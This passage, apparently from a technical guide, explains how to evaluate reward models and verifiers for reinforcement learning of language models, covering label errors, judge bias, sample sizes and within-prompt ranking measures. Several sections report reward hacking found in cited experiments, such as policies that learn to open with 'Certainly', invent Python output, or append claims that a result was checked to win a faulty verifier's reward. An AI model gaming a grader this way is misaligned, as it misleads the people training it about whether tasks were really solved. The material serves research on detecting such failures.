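| People | 160 hours at three minutes each | Any task the labellers understand | Disagreement, haste |

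An exact verifier is a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against tests. Where it applies, it is the best source of reference labels. It can still reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or accept incorrect code because the tests cover too few cases. Verma advises using hand-made good, bad and near-miss answers to test any program that gives rewards before training, and the same check works for a verifier that supplies labels.

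The verifier's labels are also coarse because they only mark each rollout as correct or incorrect. If $k$ of a prompt's 16 rollouts are correct, there are $k(16-k)$ usable pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. That gives 64 pairs if half are correct, 15 if one is, and none if all are correct or all are wrong. A team whose policy solves many of its prompts every time has to sample more prompts to get enough pairs.

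For writing, advice and most other open-ended work, reference labels usually come from a language model that is more capable than the candidate reward models. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 500 answers at about half a US cent each. At that price, 3,200 labels would cost 16 dollars. A stronger judge that reasons at length before each verdict costs more.

The judge can label each answer separately or compare answers in pairs. With 16 answers per prompt, separate labels need 16 verdicts, while a full set of comparisons needs 120. Comparisons can capture small differences that a pass-or-fail label misses, and a team that needs this detail can compare a random subset of the pairs. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because it may prefer whichever answer comes first. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) averaged the results from the two orders in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based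 Reinforcement Learning*.

A panel of judges protects against the quirks of a single model, but agreement among the judges is weak evidence that they are right. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether answers met medical and scientific criteria. Each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. On a separate set labelled by human experts, the same judges scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, and their unanimous verdict did no better than the best single judge.

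The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different measures and different answers. Some of the gap reflects disagreement among people; Mahmoud and colleagues note that 79 to 81 is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar material. Still, if the judges' errors were unrelated, combining the three should have helped more. The panel costs three times as much as one judge and may repeat that judge's mistakes.

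People are the final authority where the goal is to satisfy people, but few teams can afford to have them label everything. A sensible division is to use a verifier where one exists, a judge elsewhere, and people to measure how often the verifier and the judge are wrong.

Labellers need instructions that match the team's standard of quality, because labellers who check a list of required facts may prefer a different answer than those who assess overall quality.

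### How wrong labels distort the result

Suppose that a candidate orders a share $c$ of the pairs wrongly, that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and that both are wrong on a share $s$ of the pairs. When both are wrong about the same pair they agree, and the test counts the pair as correct. The measured accuracy is therefore

$$m = 1 - c - e + 2s.$$

If the two kinds of error are independent, $s = ce$. A perfect candidate has $c = 0$, so its measured accuracy is $1 - e$, or 90% when 10% of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between candidates, multiplying them by $1 - 2e$.

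| Wrong labels | Highest measurable accuracy | Measured result for a true 80% | A true gap of 2 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 1.2 |

Label errors that are independent of the candidates' errors leave the candidates in the right order on average, but shared errors can change the order. Suppose the strongest available judge comes from the same model family as candidate A. Candidates A and B both order 80% of pairs correctly, and 10% of the judge's labels are wrong. B's errors are independent of the judge's, so $s$ is 0.02 and B's measured accuracy is 74%. If A makes the same mistake as the judge on half of the wrongly labelled pairs, $s$ is 0.05 and A's measured accuracy is 80%. If A makes the same mistake on all of them, its measured accuracy is 90%, which is 16 points above B's even though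 the two are equally accurate.

We do not know how often models from the same family share errors in this setting. Mahmoud and colleagues chose judges from three families to reduce bias, but did not measure favouritism within a family or rule out errors that their judges share with the reward models under test. The risk of shared errors is clearest when a candidate was trained on the judge's labels. Xie and colleagues trained their small judge on GPT-4o's verdicts and measured its accuracy against GPT-4o's verdicts, so it got credit for reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes. That suited their aim of replacing an expensive judge with a cheap one, but it would not be a fair way to compare their judge with other candidates.

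The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than any of the candidates. If that is impossible, the team can label the rollouts with two judges from different families and check whether the ranking changes. A measured accuracy clearly above $1 - e$ is also a warning sign, because independent errors cannot produce it for any candidate that is better than chance.

### Auditing labels by hand

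All of this depends on $e$, which the team can estimate only by checking some labels itself. It should draw one pair from each of about 200 prompts and have two people label the pairs separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the candidates' scores. The two then discuss the pairs they disagree on. If the judge is wrong on 20 of 200 pairs, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Pairs the two people still can't agree on should be counted separately, since no reward model can be right or wrong about them.

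Xie and colleagues ran a smaller audit of GPT-4o's labels, checking 100 answers by hand for a total of 600 decisions on single criteria. Their agreement with GPT-4o, weighted by the importance of each criterion, was 90.9%. Most disagreements concerned completeness, specificity or clarity, and few concerned facts or fixed constraints. They also agreed with GPT-4o on which of two answers was better in 96.0% of 50 pairs.

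The agreement rate for pairs is probably too optimistic for a training group. The dataset included answers that a model had deliberately written to be good or bad, and people and judges agree more easily about those than about two ordinary attempts by one policy. The rate also comes from only 50 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 87% to 99%. A team should therefore audit pairs of its own rollouts instead of relying on a published agreement rate.

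After the random audit, people's time is best spent on pairs that the candidates order differently. The difference in accuracy between A and B is the share of pairs that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right, so if they disagree on 15% of pairs, only those pairs affect the comparison. These pairs are also likely to be hard, with the judge making more mistakes on them than average. The results of this second audit must stay separate from those of the first, because including the contested pairs would inflate the estimate of the judge's overall error rate.

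The team also uses the hand labels to check whether the judge and a candidate make the same errors. It counts how many of the 200 random pairs both get wrong. If the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs and each candidate on 20%, about four such pairs would be expected if their errors were independent. A count of 15 for candidate A and three for candidate B would be good evidence that the judge's labels favour A.

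### How many prompts the test needs

The team first averages the results within each prompt, which gives one accuracy figure per prompt, and then averages over prompts. The 95% interval for the mean is

$$\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of per-prompt accuracy and $n$ the number of prompts. With $s = 0.25$ and $n = 200$, it is ±3.5 points. A test with one right-or-wrong question per prompt would be about half as precise, at ±6.9 points for an accuracy near 50%, because each of its results is either 0 or 1.

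A small sample can easily make the wrong checkpoint look best. Verma describes a checkpoint that looked like the best choice after scoring 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions, but scored only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions per set. With 36 right-or-wrong questions, the 95% confidence interval is about ±16 points.

A comparison between candidates can be much more precise than either result alone. Both candidates score the same rollouts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The team should subtract B's accuracy from A's on each prompt and analyse the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends such question-level differences for comparing language models. If they have a standard deviation $s_d$, the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is

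$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that four out of five such tests would detect the difference. For a difference of 2 points and $s_d = 0.15$,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0225}{0.0004} = 441.$$

The team therefore needs about 440 prompts. If it tested each candidate on a separate set of prompts, the variance would be $2 \times 0.25^2$, and it would need 2,450 prompts per candidate.

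With the 200 prompts already stored, the interval for the difference is ±2.1 points. The team has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points but would miss a true difference of 2 points slightly more than half the time. Finding no significant difference with 200 prompts therefore does not show that A and B are equally good.

Several things raise the number of prompts needed. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.6, and the test needs about 690 prompts instead of 440. If 30% of the prompts have unanimous labels, the team must sample 630 to keep 440 usable ones. Three candidates also allow three pairwise comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that makes all the pairwise comparisons and can correct for their number with Holm's method. With three comparisons, this method requires the smallest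 p-value to be below 0.0167 instead of 0.05. Planning for that threshold takes about 590 prompts.

The standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.15 are only planning assumptions. After scoring the first 200 prompts, the team can calculate both from its own data and work out how many more prompts it needs.

Adding prompts usually helps more than adding rollouts per prompt. Suppose that true accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.22, and that having only 16 rollouts per prompt adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, for a combined standard deviation of about 0.25. With eight rollouts per prompt, the noise variance would roughly double and the combined standard deviation would rise to 0.28. But the same 3,200 rollouts would then cover 400 prompts instead of 200, and the interval would shrink from ±3.5 to ±2.7 points. Larger groups are still useful for estimating the reward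 spread within a prompt, so 16 is a reasonable compromise.

### Why to resample prompts

Sixteen rollouts per prompt form 120 pairs, so 200 prompts provide up to 24,000 pairs. These pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent would give an interval of ±0.6 points for a candidate with 70% accuracy, about six times narrower than the correct one.

The pairs are not independent. Each rollout appears in 15 of them, so one answer that the reward model scores much too high can produce 15 errors. All 120 pairs also share a prompt, and a candidate that misinterprets it may get most of them wrong. *evalci* notes that treating repeated samples in general as independent understates the standard error. The team drew prompts at random from the training set, so a different draw would have changed both the prompts and all their rollouts.

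A bootstrap imitates that process. The team draws 200 prompts from its 200 with replacement, keeping each prompt's rollouts, labels and scores together. It calculates each candidate's accuracy and the differences in accuracy between candidates, then repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity form its interval. The team must use the same draw for all candidates each time to preserve the benefit of the paired comparison. If the sample is stratified, the team redraws within each type of prompt and applies the same weights as before.

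Bootstrapping over prompts also works for quantities with no simple formula for the standard error. Wang and colleagues used it for their forecasts of quality, and counted the sign of a forecast only if its interval excluded zero.

The interval covers random variation from sampling prompts and rollouts. It does not cover systematic label errors, which stay the same in every resample, or variation between training runs with different random seeds. Averaging out the variation between seeds takes much more compute. In Verma's experiments, repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so detecting a 2-point gain between two configurations would take about 99 training runs of each.

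## Measuring whether the scores rank answers correctly within a prompt

Once every candidate has scored the stored rollouts, the team can compare the scores with the reference labels. Training uses only the differences among scores for the same prompt, so the team should make this comparison separately for each prompt.

### Four measures

Within-prompt accuracy is the share of answer pairs from the same prompt, excluding pairs with equal reference labels, that the reward model orders the same way as the labels. A pair with equal scores counts as half right, because picking between the two answers at random would be right half the time.

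Within-prompt rank correlation uses the same pairs on a different scale. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties it equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so 75% accuracy gives a τ of 0.5. A variant called τ-b corrects for ties. Both give a pair of nearly equal answers the same weight as a pair that is far apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) also uses a correlation that accounts for distance. It subtracts each prompt's mean score from its scores and its mean label from its labels, then computes Pearson's $r$ on the remainders.

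The quality of the top-scored answer among $n$ shows how well the reward model picks a winner. Landesberg expresses it as recovery:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{top}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}},$$

where the three terms are the average reference labels of the top-scored answer, a random answer and the best answer. Recovery is 0% for a reward model that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best answer.

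The last measure is a pair of error rates for rewards that either accept or reject an answer. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them as $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$. Within a prompt, accuracy with ties counted as half equals $(1+J)/2$. For example, a reward model that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%.

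| Measure | Best suited to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt accuracy | Binary labels | How large each mistake is |
| Within-prompt rank correlation | Graded labels | Whether mistakes lie near the top or the bottom |
| Top-scored answer, recovery | Both | The order of all the other answers |
| False-positive and false-negative rates | Binary labels with accept-or-reject rewards | The order among accepted answers |

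### Why pooled figures mislead

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one.

| Pairs of one correct and one wrong answer | Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 of 3 |
| Hard prompt | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 | 1 of 3 |
| One answer from each prompt | | | 9 of 10 |
| All pairs | | | 10 of 16 |

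Accuracy over all pairs is 10 of 16, or 62.5%, which looks better than chance, but within prompts it is only 1 of 6. The other ten pairs compare answers to different prompts. The reward model gets nine of them right because it gives high scores to answers on the easy prompt, where most answers are correct. Training never compares answers across prompts, and on the easy prompt, training would reinforce the wrong answer most strongly.

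Correlations have the same problem. Pearson's $r$ between scores and labels is 0.43 over all eight answers, but −0.39 after subtracting each prompt's mean.

Error rates pooled across prompts can mislead too. If the team accepts every score above 0.5, six of the eight verdicts are right and both error rates are 25%, which gives a pooled $J$ of 0.5. But the reward model has accepted all four answers to the easy prompt and rejected all four to the hard one, so $J$ is zero within each prompt and the policy learns nothing. The team should therefore calculate error rates separately for each prompt that has both correct and wrong answers, then average them.

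### How large the gap is with real judges

Landesberg measured this gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the reference label was a stored quality score.

The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.27 within prompts, compared with a pooled correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept. GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice, and recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Most of the pooled agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. This would happen if every model gave weak answers to some prompts. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two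 thirds of the pairs, which left the choice between them to chance.

Including obviously bad answers makes a judge look better without improving it. Landesberg had a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, written by Llama-3.3-70B. Adding it raised the pooled correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at comparing the ordinary answers. A test on pairs from a strong and a weak model has the same flaw, even if it only compares answers to the same prompt.

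Some judges did much better than this. In a comparison of five judges on about 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a pooled correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. The same figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 0.31, 0.23 and 18.6%. The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges.

Rescaling the scores doesn't improve the ranking within a prompt. Fitting each judge's scores to the labels with a non-decreasing curve raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because such a curve cannot reverse the order of two answers. Asking the judge to compare answers directly had mixed results. It raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four answers, its recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% when it scored each answer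 separately. Separate scoring also did better in a small test with GPT-5.

These answers came from two models and more than one set of instructions, so they vary in ways that the answers in a training group do not. Landesberg also ran a test closer to training, with four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the exact figures are unreliable. On 512 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, the gap between the correlations was smaller (0.38 pooled and 0.30 within prompts) because most of the variation in correctness was among answers to the same problem.

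Landesberg's results show how well a fixed judge picks one answer from a few. Landesberg did not train any policy and discusses reinforcement learning only as an analogy. Testing whether agreement with reference labels predicts the outcome of training would require training runs with many judges.

### Does agreement predict the trained policy?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Their verifiers are language models that grade answers against a list of criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to see a doctor. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the reward is the answer's total divided by the sum of all positive points. The tasks were medical questions from HealthBench and finance and law questions from PRBench.

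The researchers had 52 models grade answers that Qwen3 8B had written to hard HealthBench questions. Apart from one model that almost never gave a verdict, the models agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on between 50.9% and 95.5% of criteria. The researchers then chose 12 verifiers for training. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for HealthBench, and only the 8-billion-parameter policy for PRBench. They used GRPO with 120 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and no effective KL penalty. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 supplied the reference labels for measuring agreement and graded the trained policies. The researchers averaged the results over the three.

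The table gives each verifier's accuracy and the scores of the policies trained with it, on hard HealthBench tasks after about 100 steps. A dash means no run finished.

| Verifier | Accuracy | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 82% | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
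| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 14B | 72% | 0.29 | – | 0.21 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 66% | 0.27 | – | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

For the 8B policy, the correlation between accuracy and final score in these rounded figures is 0.35 across all 12 verifiers. It is 0.86 without Qwen3 8B, and about 0.4 among the seven remaining verifiers with an accuracy of at least 76%. As with benchmark scores, accuracy was therefore good for identifying weak verifiers but much less useful for choosing among good ones. It also did not predict the worst result, which came from Qwen3 8B. That verifier agreed with the references on 77% of criteria, yet all three policies trained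 with it ended below their starting scores.

Plesner and colleagues could not explain this failure. Qwen3 8B graded a copy of itself in only one of the three runs, so self-grading cannot be the whole cause. In the screening, Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, the highest rate among the verifiers they chose, but they do not connect this with the failure. A team should count missing verdicts separately, because accuracy on the remaining criteria does not reflect them.

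On PRBench, large differences in verifier accuracy often made little difference to the policy's score. In finance, six of the eight verifiers ranged in accuracy from 81% to 91%, but all six produced policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, up from 0.23 before training. GPT oss 120B had an accuracy of 90%, but its policy reached only 0.38. By the end of that run, 96% of the policy's answers were cut off at the length limit, up from 9% at the start. In law, GPT oss 120B again produced the weakest policy, this time out of seven, despite an accuracy of 89%.

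The paper's data support the claim that a team often does not need the most expensive verifier, which is narrower than the full title's claim that training is "robust to erroneous rewards". Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, and policies trained with Gemma scored on average one point (0.01) below the best policy in each comparison. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing these results. A team could decide in advance to use the cheapest verifier with an accuracy of at least 80%, but policies trained under that rule scored on average 2.7 points below the best. On a HealthBench set that mixed hard and easier tasks, the gap was 6.2 points, and the rule achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

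Verifier errors did more harm to smaller policies. On the same mixed set, the 1.7B policy scored 0.29 before training, and only three of 11 verifiers raised its score. The 4B policy started at 0.38, and only three of eight verifiers raised its score. GPT oss 20B agreed with the references on 84% of criteria in this set but lowered both policies' scores.

The experiment also doesn't test the measures defined above. It calculates accuracy on single criteria pooled across answers and prompts, ignoring their weights, whereas GRPO uses the differences among total scores for one prompt, as the researchers point out. The hard-task accuracies come from only 20 tasks with roughly 230 criteria, so their 95% intervals are at least ±5 points, which is nearly the gap between the two Gemma models. The researchers did not run controlled repeats with different seeds, so some of the differences between policies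 may be due to chance. Because the same language models measured agreement and graded the policies, any preference they share with a verifier could raise both the agreement and the grades.

Rubric rewards may also tolerate more grading errors than most. A HealthBench answer has about 11 criteria, so unrelated mistakes on single criteria partly cancel out in the total, which cannot happen when the reward is a single right-or-wrong verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment in which judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An 80% threshold from one kind of task is therefore unsafe to use on another.

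### Why random errors can average out

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. Random errors occur with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the prompt or the answer, such as a particular word or format.

With random errors, a wrong answer receives an average reward of FPR and a correct one receives 1 − FNR. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the averages are 0.1 and 0.8. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared 0.1 and leaves a difference of 0.7, which is $J$. An error-free verifier would give a difference of 1. Individual errors push the policy in unrelated directions, while the 0.7 difference favours correct answers at every step. Over hundreds of steps the errors largely cancel, so the policy still learns to give correct answers, but more slowly.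 If $J$ is zero, the policy has nothing to learn from, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. This calculation is exact when advantages are computed only by subtracting the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the difference.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who also worked on the cheap-verifier study, tested this earlier on code in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of each advantage, so with a probability $p$ of reversal the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the true one, or 60% of it at $p = 20\%$. The model's final score was within one point of the error-free result of 0.890 for error rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially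 lower at 40% or more. The tolerance at 20% is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

Reversing the rewards of individual answers at random did more damage than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. One likely reason is the effect on groups in which all eight answers are wrong. Reversing the whole group keeps the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. Reversing one answer gives it a reward of 1 while the others stay at 0, and GRPO assigns that wrong answer an advantage of 2.6.

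These experiments drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the errors could cancel out, but a real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the two models differ in both how often they err and which mistakes they make.

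### Why systematic errors are learned

An error that always rewards the same feature pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this on arithmetic problems by adding chosen errors to an exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With the exact verifier, the average reward for both models rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

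One faulty verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving because it already received full reward. Another verifier accepted any answer containing "python", and the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact verifier.

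The outcome depended on how common the rewarded feature was at the start and on how good the answers containing it were. Egashira and colleagues measured the second factor with the conditional advantage,

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i^{\text{exact}},$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ answers that contain the feature, and $A_i^{\text{exact}}$ is the advantage that an exact verifier would give to answer $i$. If the feature was common and $C$ was negative, training collapsed. If $C$ was positive, accuracy tended to level off, even for features that were rare at first. Rare features with a negative $C$ mostly disappeared without doing harm. The researchers estimated both quantities before training, from 16 rollouts for each of 640 questions. A team with reference labels can do the same with its stored rollouts.

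The error rate alone would not have predicted these outcomes. One faulty verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number. A version that accepted such answers on only one side made fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained with it were worse.

Errors that recur on particular prompts are not always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied mistakes in an existing set of code tests instead of adding artificial ones. Before training, Gupta and Joshi measured how often the tests for each task accepted wrong programs (false positives), then compared these rates with what happened in training. They report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently found no general way to pass faulty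 tests.

### False positives and false negatives

False negatives usually delay learning. The most extreme verifier in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, an unwanted habit, and then improved at arithmetic almost as usual. If a verifier rejected every answer to a class of prompts, however, the policy would learn nothing about them. Unlike false negatives, false positives reward wrong answers, and if the policy can produce them at will, training gives it no incentive to solve the task. A weak verifier may therefore look adequate on stored rollouts and fail later, once training has made its false positives common.

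Even when errors are random, false positives are somewhat more harmful than false negatives. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy scored 20.8 with error-free rewards. With $J$ held at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The reason may be that on hard prompts, even a low false-positive rate can make many of the rewarded answers wrong. If 10% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts all of them plus 10% of the wrong ones, 47% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it instead rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, every rewarded answer is correct, although $J$ is 0.9 in both cases.

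The balance between the two types of error varies widely between graders. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A learned reward model, tested on other data, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so the team should report both rates.

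### The three candidates

In the invented example, an exact verifier labels the rollouts for the 160 mathematics and code prompts, and a judge grades those for the 40 writing prompts from 1 to 10. All 16 rollouts have the same label on 40 of the mathematics and code prompts, so the within-prompt measures use the other 120, where half of the rollouts are correct on average. All three candidates give scores between 0 and 1, and the team treats an answer as accepted if its score is above 0.5. The results below are also invented.

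| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy, mathematics and code | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| Within-prompt accuracy | 66% | 73% | 72% |
| Top-scored answer is correct | 70% | 84% | 66% |
| Recovery | 40% | 68% | 32% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 20% | 38% |
| False-negative rate | 36% | 38% | 20% |
| Kendall's τ, writing | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Candidate A comes first on pooled accuracy and last on within-prompt accuracy. Its scores separate easy prompts from hard ones well, but that doesn't help in training. The 95% interval for a difference between two candidates is ±2.7 points on 120 prompts, using the planning value of 0.15 for the standard deviation of per-prompt differences. B's 7-point lead over A is therefore clear, but its 1-point lead over C could easily be chance. On writing, A leads B by 0.06, which is within the interval of about ±0.09 for 40 prompts.

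B and C have nearly the same accuracy and the same $J$ of 0.42, but they make different mistakes. C accepts far more wrong answers and gives a wrong answer its highest score on 41 of the 120 prompts. The team reads the 41 answers and finds that 29 end with a sentence claiming that the result has been checked. The policy could add that sentence to any answer. It already appears in 15% of the stored rollouts, and those rollouts are correct less often than others for the same prompts, so the conditional advantage is negative. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse under these conditions. B gives a wrong answer its highest score on 19 prompts, and those answers have no obvious feature in common, so the team ranks B above C.

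## Checking that the scores differ enough to teach

Within-prompt accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. A candidate can rank every pair correctly and still give a policy's answers such similar scores that the policy learns slowly. If the algorithm rescales the scores, the policy may instead learn from meaningless differences.

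### How reward variance limits the speed of training

Razin and colleagues measure reward spread as the variance of the scores for one policy's answers to a prompt $x$:

$$V(x) = \text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled independently from the policy $\pi$. The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between two such answers. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly affect it.

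Their main theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount $\gamma$. If $\bar V$ is the average of $V(x)$ over the training prompts at the start, then

$$t_\gamma \geq c\,\bar V^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. The bound holds whether progress means a higher score from the reward model or higher true quality. Dividing the variance by eight doubles the minimum time. A high variance guarantees nothing, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

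The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the average score is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Each term is close to zero if the answer is unlikely or if its score is close to the average. Squaring the terms and adding them up gives at most $V$, so the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. A similar limit applies to a neural network.

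A small initial gradient alone would not prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly after a few updates. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small, so the gradient grows slowly and the policy's weights stay close to their starting values for a long time.

Suppose a tabular policy has two equally likely answers, scored 0 and 1. The variance of the scores is 0.25, and the two gradient terms are −0.25 and +0.25. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.51 instead, the answers rank in the same order, but the gradient terms shrink to ±0.0025. Without a KL penalty, training then takes exactly 100 times as long. The theorem's lower bound on training time grows by a factor of only about 22, so the real slowdown can be much larger than the bound implies.

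### Why an accurate reward model can be slow

A reward model with almost any accuracy can have low or high variance in its scores. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer about half the time and a good one about half the time, and rarely writes anything else. One reward model scores these two answers 0.50 and 0.51, and also ranks every other possible answer correctly. Another scores them 0.2 and 0.8, but misranks the answers that the policy rarely writes. The second model is less accurate over all possible answers, but the policy can learn from a score gap 60 times as large.

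Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for tabular policies. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long, because it scores all the likely answers nearly alike. Another reward model orders almost every pair wrongly but trains the policy much faster, because it gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others. Training makes that answer more likely, which is enough to raise the policy's average quality. The time this takes is at most proportional to $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's starting probability. This bound is small only if the policy already writes the answer reasonably often.

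The same construction shows why the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good answer 1, and another only to good answer 2. A policy that sometimes writes answer 1 but almost never writes answer 2 learns quickly from the first reward model and gets almost constant scores from the second. The second is better for a policy that sometimes writes answer 2 but almost never writes answer 1, so a single leaderboard ranking cannot be right for both policies.

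These proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but real training estimates each gradient from a few rollouts. They also cover only the time needed to reach a fixed improvement. Over a longer run, a less accurate reward model is more likely to lead to overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

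### The experiments with RLOO

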